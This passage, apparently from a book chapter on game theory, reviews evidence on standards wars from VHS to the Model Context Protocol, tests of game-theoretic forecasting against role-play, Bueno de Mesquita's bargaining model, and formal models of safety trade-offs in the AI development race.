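The theory therefore predicts that one standard will tend to win, but not which one. Arthur accepted this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* and doubted whether anyone could build accurate forecasting models for such markets. The prediction of a single winner also has exceptions. If the network effect in the example stopped growing after the first ten owners, it could never add more than 2, and both formats would keep the buyers who preferred them.

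Early leads are also less decisive in practice than the example suggests. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* illustrates lock-in with Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, but Facebook and Google both started behind.

### VHS and Betamax

Sony's Betamax also lost an early lead. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1991), in *The Triumph of VHS over Beta*, report that Betamax accounted for most home recorders made from 1975 to 1977. The rival VHS format, which the Victor Company of Japan introduced in 1976, overtook it in 1978. Betamax sales rose until 1985, but its market share kept falling.

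Econometric studies support the idea that network effects then widened the gap. Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, estimated that the larger VHS network explained at least 70 to 87 per cent of the difference in sales, measured in logarithms, in each year from 1981 to 1988. In the early 1980s most of that advantage came from the expected growth of VHS, which is what the theory predicts if buyers look ahead. But the data begin three years after VHS took the lead, so they can't show why it did.

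Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated for an earlier period that Betamax would probably have dominated by 1985 if Sony had pushed its recorders hard at the start. That agrees with Arthur's claim that early events can have large effects. Both results depend on the researchers' models of how people choose, and nobody can test them by experiment.

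The contest between VHS and Betamax is often used to show that the worse technology can win. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published Arthur's early work, describes Betamax as technologically better. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disagreed. *Why Blu-ray vs. HD-DVD Is Not VHS vs. Betamax* (Christ and Slowak, 2009) summarizes their argument that VHS won because its tapes ran longer. People mainly used recorders to tape television, and many films and sports broadcasts lasted more than two hours. VHS makers increased recording time to four hours and then six, while Betamax offered about half as much.

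The two explanations are compatible. Longer tapes and early licences to other manufacturers could have put VHS ahead, and network effects could then have turned that lead into dominance. But in that case buyers did not get stuck with a format that was worse for their purposes.

### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous supposed example of a bad standard that survived. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to the typewriters of the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If those results are right, employers could easily have profited from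 switching but failed to do so for decades.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's comparison badly designed and noted that Dvorak, who stood to gain from it, had been serving as a Navy expert on such studies. They gave more weight to a 1956 government experiment by Earle Strong, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. QWERTY typists given extra training then improved more than the ten who had switched. Dvorak's supporters have accused Strong of bias, but later ergonomic studies found at most a modest advantage for Dvorak.

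David later replied that his argument never depended on QWERTY being inefficient. His main claim was that history can determine an outcome and then keep it in place. Liebowitz and Margolis answered that this matters for policy only if people at the time knew of a better alternative and could have reached it. In *Unlocking Technology*, Spulber also criticizes the idea that network effects make markets fail.

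Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger factual case, since there is no good evidence that QWERTY is much worse for its users than other layouts. But QWERTY does show that a standard can last a very long time. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in a few seconds, and hardly anyone does, though that could be because the gain is small or because relearning to type is tedious.

Railway track gauges are a better-documented example of persistence. As the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains, a railway gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to, so each new line has a reason to copy its neighbours.

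### DVD and DIVX

If expectations matter, a company might hold back a rival just by announcing a product. Dranove and Gandal (2003) tested this in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*. Electronics companies and film studios had agreed on a single format, the DVD, to avoid another war like the one over videocassettes, and the first players reached American shops in early 1997. On 8 September that year, the retailer Circuit City announced a rival format, DIVX. Its discs would cost $4 or $5 and play for 48 hours, after which the owner would have to pay again. DIVX players could play DVDs, but DVD players could not play DIVX discs. Several large studios promised to supply films, although the format did not go on sale nationally for another year.

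Dranove and Gandal used monthly DVD player sales from April 1997 to June 2000 and allowed for price, season and the films available. They found a clear network effect: each one-point rise in the percentage of the 100 biggest box-office hits released on DVD raised player sales by about 5 per cent. They also estimated that the announcement of DIVX, a rival format, cut DVD player sales by about 20 per cent in the last four months of 1997.

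The second result is weak evidence, because an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about one time in seven even if the announcement had no effect. The result also depends on what Christmas sales would normally have been for a product in its first year. Sales grew by 56 per cent between the third and fourth quarters of 1997 and by 87 per cent between the same quarters of 1998. The difference is consistent with an effect but could have other causes. However, some people on internet forums at the time said they were waiting to see which format won.

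In any case, the effect did not last. By mid-1999 Americans had at least 1.9 million DVD players and at most 165,000 DIVX players, and Circuit City abandoned DIVX. The format with the head start won, as the simple model predicts. Making DIVX players compatible with DVDs may also have hurt DIVX, because a studio that released a film on DVD could reach owners of either player.

### Did anyone name the winner in advance?

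Blu-ray and HD DVD, two high-definition successors to the DVD, went on sale in 2006. Their contest is a good test of forecasting because analysts published their predictions before it was decided.

The research firm Forrester predicted in October 2005 that Blu-ray would beat HD DVD, before either format had reached the market. Engadget's *Forrester declares Blu-ray undisputed winner* (2005) reported the forecast with some scorn. Forrester repeated it a year later, counting more than 100 manufacturers behind Blu-ray and 10 behind HD DVD. The firm made the same forecast in September 2007, though High-Def Digest (2007) noted that it had become more guarded after the studio Paramount decided to support only HD DVD.

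Other forecasters disagreed. The analyst firm Screen Digest, in TV Technology's *Prediction*, expected a draw and an eventual merger of the two formats. Fortt (2006), in *HD DVD vs. Blu-ray*, thought HD DVD would win the first Christmas because its players were cheaper, but did not predict the final result. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, interviewed several professors in late 2006. Two thought both formats might survive, as Apple's computers had survived alongside Windows. A third expected a clear winner within a year, and a fourth suspected that downloads would make both formats irrelevant.

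In January 2008 Warner Bros., which had been releasing films in both formats, chose Blu-ray alone. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the next month. The research firm Gartner forecast a Blu-ray victory only after Warner's decision (Digital Trends, *Gartner Forecasts Blu-ray Victory in 2008*).

Forrester therefore picked the winner more than two years early, but with only two formats, a coin toss would have had an even chance of doing the same. Forrester's reasoning loosely followed the theory, since more backers should mean more films and more buyers. But it relied on a count of supporters, and people who knew the same theory and history predicted that the two formats would coexist.

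The formats also did not tip as Arthur's model describes. Christ and Slowak argue that most consumers waited and that the studios decided the contest. Neither side had a clear lead in film releases until Warner switched, and shares of disc sales moved with the studios' commitments. Sales may also have influenced the studios, because Blu-ray discs were outselling HD DVDs in 2007, helped by the Blu-ray drive in every PlayStation 3. A model of this contest would need to include a few large studios that watched each other, as well as many buyers.

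### Modems and a market that stayed split

In 1997 US Robotics sold X2 and a group led by Rockwell and Lucent sold K56flex, two incompatible technologies for almost doubling the speed of dial-up internet connections, to 56 kilobits a second. Customers got the higher speed only if their internet provider had installed matching equipment, and people in the industry expected providers to converge on one of the two.

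The formal models did not predict how firms behaved when technical standards competed. Angelique Augereau, Shane Greenstein and Marc Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War*, studied internet service providers that competed for the same local callers. Network effects pulled buyers towards a common standard, but a provider was less likely to adopt a modem technology the more of its local rivals had adopted it. This is probably because two providers with the same technology have to compete on price for every modem owner in town, whereas providers with different technologies each have a group of customers who can't easily leave.

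The split ended in early 1998, when the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets communications standards, agreed on a single specification, V.90. The new standard drew on both technologies, and owners could upgrade many existing modems with new software. *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading here, because negotiations inside the agency and events in the market influenced each other throughout.

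### Why standards committees are slow

Companies often take disputes over technical standards to a committee before they start selling anything. In 1988 Farrell and Saloner modelled the committee process as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own technology until one gives way.

Suppose two companies each lose 1 for every month of delay, and a company gains an extra 10 if the committee picks its technology instead of its rival's. Holding out for another month is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to give way. In equilibrium, each company has a 1/10 chance of giving way each month, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

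| Extra value of winning | Monthly chance that each side gives way | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 5 months |
| 20 | 5% | about 10 months |
| 40 | 2.5% | about 20 months |

If the prize is worth 10, the two companies together lose an average of 10 through delay, which cancels out the whole prize. Farrell and Saloner still found that committees are more likely than markets to end with a common standard, though they take longer. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, add that delay can be useful if the side with the better technology holds out longer. They also show that letting a neutral party break deadlocks can do better than either waiting or choosing at random.

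*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) presents a different model, in which proposals improve over time and companies can offer each other concessions. Some delay is therefore worthwhile, but it becomes excessive when companies have a private stake in particular technologies and concessions are an inefficient way to reach agreement.

Simcoe tested this on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its members were mostly academics and government researchers at first, but the private-sector share of participants rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Simcoe measured that share for each committee and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

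Commercial technologies might take longer simply because they are more complicated, so Simcoe compared standards with documents that the task force publishes through the same process, often in the same committee, but that don't become official standards. Companies have little reason to fight over these other documents. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. The rise in participation over the 1990s therefore added about eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents only within the same committee, and rises to 12.3 days with a method that accounts for controversial proposals being moved off the standards track. The effect was largest for applications, where companies had the most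 new products to protect.

This is one of the better tests of a model in this field because it checks a directional prediction against a sensible comparison group. It doesn't show which model is right, though, since the war of attrition also predicts longer delays when the stakes rise. Simcoe's model more distinctively predicts longer delays when concessions are harder to make. Standards with academic or non-profit authors, who have less to trade, took about five months longer than the comparison would suggest, but within committees that gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant.

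### The Model Context Protocol

In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a free specification for connecting AI models to outside tools and data such as calendars, databases and company files. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools could require 200 separate connectors without a common specification, but only 30 implementations with one, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

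Anthropic's rivals quickly adopted its protocol. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google DeepMind followed in April, and Microsoft had built it into several products by May. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block, under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

This looks like tipping among companies whose interests mostly aligned. Each new tool made the protocol more useful to every application, and each new application gave toolmakers another reason to support it. The committee models help to explain the speed. Anthropic charged no royalties and AI companies earn their money from models, so a company gained little extra from having its own connector become the standard. In a war of attrition, the sides give in sooner when they have less to gain from winning.

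The case fits less well with Katz and Shapiro's 1985 prediction that companies with small networks tend to favour compatibility and companies with large ones tend to resist it. Anthropic, which had far fewer consumers than OpenAI, behaved as predicted. But OpenAI, which had launched its own plug-in system in 2023 and later closed it, should have resisted MCP. Perhaps it judged that it would lose few customers by sharing connectors, or that toolmakers had already adopted MCP too widely for a rival protocol to catch up.

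All of these explanations were made after the event. MCP was also easy to adopt, and an application can support two protocols at once, whereas few households wanted two video recorders. A harder test would be a standard that let customers move their history and settings from one company's assistant to another's, because the company with the most users would have much more to lose.

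## Game-theoretic forecasts tested against other methods

A single correct forecast, such as Forrester's for Blu-ray, is little evidence of how well a forecasting method works. A better test is to apply several methods to the same set of conflicts and count how often each one identifies what the parties decided. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran such tests. He also asked 474 game theorists for evidence that their methods could predict real conflicts, but none of the replies contained substantial evidence.

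### Green's contests

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six real conflicts, most of them disguised. Participants read a short description and chose the most likely decision from a list of three to six. One group, mostly students, used their own judgement. Game theorists received the same material by email and were asked to apply their expertise. Other students acted out the conflict, each taking one part, such as a union negotiator or a mediator. Each group usually had up to an hour to bargain, and its decision counted as its forecast.

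Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. Averaged across the six conflicts, 37 per cent of their 99 forecasts were right, compared with 28 per cent of 207 forecasts from unaided judgement and 64 per cent of 158 from role-plays. Random guesses would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came mostly from one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product. In that case, 84 per cent of the game theorists' forecasts were right, against 34 per cent for unaided judgement. But nobody represented the company's opponents, so there was no bargaining to predict. When Armstrong (2002) excluded the case in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, the game theorists' average fell to 28 per cent, about the same as guessing, while role-playing still averaged 61 per cent.

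Some commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theory better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore dropped the drug company conflict and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
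|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel executives consider new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
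| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The 23 game theorists did no better than the students. A working-paper version, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), put the students at 32 per cent from a slightly larger set of forecasts. The tie depends on excluding the drug company case. If it were included, role-play would still be far ahead, averaging about 63 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for game theorists and 31 per cent for unaided judgement.

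These results were surprising, because 77 academics, students, managers and others who had not yet heard them gave median accuracy estimates of 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-playing. Role-playing became more accurate when Green combined forecasts. The most common role-play decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

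### Was the test fair to game theory?

Role-playing beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance only about once in 250 times, though eight is a small sample, as Green accepted. It is harder to know whether the conflicts were typical. Green picked ones that were already well documented, and in most cases the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict had ended.

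The game theorists also spent little time on each conflict, an average of about 40 minutes in the 2002 study. Green replied that those who took longer were no more accurate, and that nine of the twelve who answered a follow-up question thought more time would not have changed their forecasts. More experienced game theorists did no better either. In the combined data, those with less than five years' experience were right 38 per cent of the time, and those with five years or more were right 29 per cent of the time.

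The most serious objection is that the game theorists didn't have to build a game. Green asked them how they had reached their forecasts, and five economics students rated the replies for how far they applied game theory. The average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts were more accurate when the replies showed more knowledge of game theory (48 per cent against 33), but a gap that size could easily be due to chance. Green had defined game theory as what game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and argued that if they didn't build models, they must have thought doing so was useless or too much work. That is a fair test of whether to hire a game theorist, but not of game theory itself, and in 2005 Green conceded that nobody had formally tested the theory separately from the theorists.

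Armstrong considered these criticisms and concluded that the design, if anything, favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and whose names Green would publish. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because much of the role-play data came from his own earlier research. He had also told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if it dealt reasonably with reviewers' substantive concerns. The best answer to this problem would be for game theorists to repeat the study, as Green invited them to do.

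Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of Expertise For Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that other experts also did badly when they used unaided judgement. They were little better than novices, and neither group was much better than guessing. Game theorists therefore seem to share a common difficulty in working out alone how several people will react to one another. Role-players don't have to work it out, because they react to each other directly. For example, the nurses were angry that management had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors much larger rises, and a student playing a nurse can feel some of that anger.

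### Language models as role-players

Role-playing takes several people an hour for each forecast, and language models could do it far more cheaply. However, recent studies have mostly examined how such models behave in simulations, not whether they can predict real decisions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six language models with human players in geopolitical simulations. Gemini's and Claude's choices were the closest to people's, especially in the first round, but nearly all the models diverged from human choices in later rounds. The models also tended to favour stability and avoid risk. Both findings are a problem for forecasting, because real conflicts are often settled late and cautious players would make a simulated crisis look safer than the real one.

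WarAgent comes closer to a historical test. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), this system used language models to simulate past conflicts, including both world wars. But the models' training data covered those wars, so a simulation that matches history may only be reproducing that data. *TradeWar* (2026), which tests negotiating skill in an anonymised trade dispute, describes its scope as "non-predictive". A fair test would repeat Green's design with conflicts that ended after the models were trained.

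### Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Green's game theorists relied mostly on judgement. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who joined William Riker in arguing for selectively spreading nuclear weapons, has instead used a computer model to make forecasts since the 1980s. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the original model and a more complex successor.

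The original model needs three numbers for each player. Position is what the player is currently asking for, on a scale that covers the possible outcomes. Influence is how far the player could sway others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is how much attention the player will give the issue. The numbers usually come from interviews with specialists. In another article, Bueno de Mesquita argues that specialists are a good source of facts but poor at prediction. But influence and salience are partly matters of judgement, so the model still depends on the specialists' judgement.

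Suppose a government is deciding how strictly to limit pollution, from 0 for no limit to 100 for the strictest.

| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 0 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Finance ministry | 40 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Prime minister | 60 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Environment ministry | 100 | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |

Averaging the positions by weight gives a simple forecast of 45. The weighted median is 40, the finance ministry's position, because no more than half the total weight lies on either side of it.

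The next step is to calculate whether each player will challenge each of the others. Suppose the environment ministry demands that the finance ministry accept 100. Salience is used as the chance of resistance, so the finance ministry resists with probability 0.3 and otherwise gives in. If it resists, every player backs whichever of the two positions is closer to its own, with a force equal to its weight times the difference between its distances from the two positions. Support for 100 is 30 × 60 = 1,800. Support for 40 is 40 × 60 + 30 × 60 + 20 × 20 = 4,600. The environment ministry would therefore win 1,800/6,400, or 28 per cent, of such contests.

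If a win is worth 60 to the environment ministry and a loss −60, the challenge is worth

0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (0.28 × 60 − 0.72 × 60) ≈ 34

The environment ministry can expect no gain unless it challenges the finance ministry, because the model assumes that players who are free to move shift towards the weighted median, and the finance ministry is already there. The environment ministry would probably lose an open fight, but it makes its demand anyway because the finance ministry doesn't care enough to fight.

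The model repeats this calculation from the other player's point of view and estimates how each player thinks the other sees the dispute. The results indicate whether the two will clash, compromise or leave each other alone, or whether one will give in. Players then change their positions, and the process starts again.

The 2011 version models each pairing as a more detailed game, in which players don't know whether an opponent would rather coerce than compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. They start by treating each possibility as equally likely and revise their beliefs as the opponent acts. A fourth input, resolve, runs from 0 for a player that refuses any compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal. The game ends when another round would leave the players worse off on average, and the forecast is a weighted average of the credible proposals.

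Only part of this forecasting method relies on equilibrium reasoning. Bueno de Mesquita also needed what he calls "arbitrary heuristic rules", for instance to estimate the costs of a clash and to decide when the bargaining stops. He reports that forecasts got worse when he removed one source of uncertainty from the model. Such adjustments are sensible in a forecasting tool, but they make it hard to tell how much of any success is due to game theory.

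### The 90 per cent claim

The host of a 2009 talk by Bueno de Mesquita, *The Predictioneers Game*, said that Bueno de Mesquita claimed to be right 90 per cent of the time, and listed successes including the Gulf War and the choice of Leonid Brezhnev's successor. The 90 per cent figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. In an article published by the Hoover Institution, Feder said the agency had tested Bueno de Mesquita's model on scores of issues, with each forecast made before the event, but Bueno de Mesquita cites Feder's evaluations as covering more than 1,700 cases.

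These forecasts were made in advance, but the meaning of "right" is loose. Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that it is not as clear as he would like. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, pointed out that Feder's 1995 evaluation also found the government analysts who had supplied the model's inputs to be right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the more important comparison. By his account, both the model and the analysts pointed in the right direction 90 per cent of the time, but the model was exactly right about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and was correct when the two disagreed.

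If that summary is accurate, the model added something useful to what the analysts knew, but the improvement may not have come from the strategic calculations. It could instead have come from combining the positions of all the players, weighted by how much they matter, which a simple average also does in the pollution example.

### Models tested on European Union decisions

A team led by Robert Thomson made it possible to separate the two. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), it collected data on 162 disputed issues in European legislation, covering each player's position, its influence and how much the issue mattered to it, and compared the predictions of many models with the outcomes. Bueno de Mesquita's original model performed much worse than in Feder's evaluations. Christopher Achen, a member of the team, found that the weighted average of the players' starting positions did at least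 as well as any of the more complex models.

Bueno de Mesquita answered that the model was designed for disputes in which players can coerce each other. European governments negotiate constantly and can trade a concession today for a favour later. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, an article about the same comparison, had already raised this difference between repeated and single games. In 2011 Bueno de Mesquita tested both his models on the 162 issues and on nine others for which Thomson had estimates of resolve. The table shows average errors on a scale of 0 to 100, with all players given equal influence.

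| Method | Nine issues with resolve data | 162 issues without it |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 8.9 | 22.8 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 11.8 | 22.5 |
| Median starting position | 29.4 | 28.2 |

The new model was a large improvement on the original. Across the 162 issues, though, its average error was slightly larger than that of the weighted average, which doesn't model strategy. Its median error was slightly smaller, 12.7 against 14.4. Its average error was also smaller, 16.9 against 19.4, on the issues where no existing policy would stay in force if talks failed. Bueno de Mesquita expected tougher bargaining on those issues, so this result supports his explanation, although there were only 37 of them.

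The new model's low average error on the nine issues depends entirely on the estimates of each player's resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita set every player's resolve to 50, the error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted average. Knowing who is willing to compromise is valuable, but the estimates are useful for forecasting only if experts can make them beforehand, since anyone who knows how a dispute ended will be tempted to describe the side that gave way as flexible.

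A different formal model did better on the same data. *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) compared several models and found that the best was a version of Nash's bargaining solution that took account of how much each player cared about the issue. Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, the model's average error on the 162 issues was 19.5. A formal model can therefore beat a simple average, though this one contains no threats or bluffs.

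### Are the models meant to forecast?

Six of the game theorists who declined to take part in Green's first study said applying game theory to such problems was inappropriate. One wrote that the aim was "not to predict what shall happen here" but to help one of the players act in its own interest. Another said one can learn interesting things by recognising a game of chicken, but not what real players will do. Others disagree. Green quotes the economist Colin Camerer, who listed prediction as one of game theory's two important uses.

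Giving advice also requires prediction. In the game of chicken, the best move depends on what the other side will do, so an adviser has to predict the opponent's move before recommending one. Green similarly suggests in *Embroiled in a conflict* that other uses of game theory may be ill founded if its forecasts are not valid.

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In his example, a theory that assumes an expert billiards player knows the equations of motion can predict his shots well, even if he doesn't know them. By this standard, a model can treat a government as a single rational decision-maker even though it isn't one. But it counts against a model if its predictions fail or if a simpler method predicts equally well, which is why the weighted average is a problem for the more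 complex European models.

Ariel Rubinstein, a leading game theorist, compares models to fables. A fable leaves out most of life to make one point clearly, and nobody rejects the story of the hare and the tortoise because hares don't race. Selten's chain-store game works well as a fable about how far ahead people reason. On this view a model can be inconsistent or dull, but no observation could refute it. Rubinstein is therefore sceptical that game theory gives useful practical advice. A strategist who uses a model to tell a government to build more missiles can't defend that model as a fable.

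Robert Sugden took a position between these two in *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples is Schelling's model of segregation, in which two groups of people move around a grid. The grid ends up sharply divided even though each person is content to be in a local minority as long as about a third of the neighbours belong to the same group. Sugden argues that we learn about real cities from this imaginary one much as we learn about one real city from another, and that our confidence should depend on how believable the imaginary city is. Evidence about how people choose where to live could count against the model, and so could finding that the result disappears when an arbitrary detail changes. One result of the memoryless research races fails this second test, because extra rivals have the opposite effect on each firm's effort when firms pay their costs at the start.

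Donald Green and Ian Shapiro thought political scientists had made such defences too easily. Their *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) examined work on American politics and found few predictions that were both new and well supported. Their best-known example was voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a self-interested person who finds voting at all inconvenient should stay at home, but millions vote. Theorists responded by adding a payoff for doing one's civic duty, which made the theory fit the turnout but produced no new predictions. Green and Shapiro also objected to researchers who declare a theory inapplicable wherever it fails. Bueno de Mesquita's explanation of the European results is open to that objection, though he did test it on the 37 less cooperative issues.

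Defenders such as the political scientist Bernard Grofman answered that the theory of voting should be judged by its directional predictions, such as higher turnout when an election is close. That defence is reasonable if those predictions are correct and do better than rival explanations, but Green and Shapiro found the evidence mixed.

Erev, Roth and colleagues proposed a way to measure how useful a model is even when statistical tests reject it. They calculate how many observations of a game are needed for the average observation to predict new players' behavior as well as the model does. Suppose cooperation rates vary between pairs of players with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a model's prediction is 10 points from the true average. The average of *n* pairs typically misses the true average by 20/√*n* points, which is 10 when *n* is 4, so the model predicts about as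 well as four observations. Such a model helps a lot when there are no data but adds very little to hundreds of observed pairs. The method works only where many people play the same game, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but impossible for a nuclear crisis.

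## What models of the AI race assume and predict

The race to build the most advanced AI is happening only once, so there are no earlier ones to average over. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, gave this lack of data as their reason for modelling the race mathematically. Most such models start from the research race and add the danger, absent from patent races, that a team that hurries may cause a disaster that also ruins its rivals. The models differ over what rivals can see, whether they can respond and who suffers from a disaster, and these differences lead to conflicting advice.

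### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher in the last section.) Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

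Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore gives up on winning if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/*e*), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

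| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster risk if e = 0.25 | Disaster risk if e = 0.5 | Disaster risk if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In one model of the AI race, the most capable team always wins, but a close runner-up forces it to take risks. If the top two teams are equally capable, they take no safety precautions.

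The formula gives only the safest of several equilibria. In the example, the leader could also choose a safety level of 0.3 and the runner-up 0.1. Neither would gain by changing its level alone, although the runner-up would regret winning with so little safety. The leader's level could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, so the model predicts a range rather than the single value the formula gives.

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and companies could lower it by agreeing to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a promise by the winner to donate a fraction of its profits to good causes. If the winner donates half, and companies consider a donation only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as enmity of 0.28 without the promise. With a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster falls from 60 per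 cent to 28 per cent. This works only if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that its AI might make it powerful enough not to.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table shows results from their formulas with enmity set to 0.5.

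| Teams | µ | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table, but adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

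Danger is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because they then can't tell when cutting corners would be decisive. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that danger rises the more teams know about each other. The table contradicts this when µ is 1, where revealing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. The body of the paper notes such exceptions, which occur when enmity and µ are both low.

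Armstrong and colleagues justified including the case of total ignorance by arguing that AI teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That was reasonable in 2013, but companies that publish test scores for every new model can now at least rank themselves. Comparing private with public knowledge of capability is therefore more useful today.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to develop a dangerous military technology. It compares races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each state knows only its own. States that know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, the model usually predicts less risk when capabilities are public. It also usually predicts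 more danger when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

### When a laggard takes the risk

In Armstrong's model with full information, the runner-up never builds the AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait and learn how to make it safer. If the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard facing a very hostile rival may not wait.

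An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a laggard that waits has a 20 per cent chance of winning safely, and otherwise the leader wins safely. With the payoffs in Armstrong's model, waiting is worth 0.2 + 0.8(1 − *e*), or 1 − 0.8*e*. If using the technology now has a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of disaster, the laggard should use it when *e* is above 0.5. A less capable laggard, with only a 30 per cent chance of success, should wait unless *e* is above about 0.88.

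### Imitation instead of calculation

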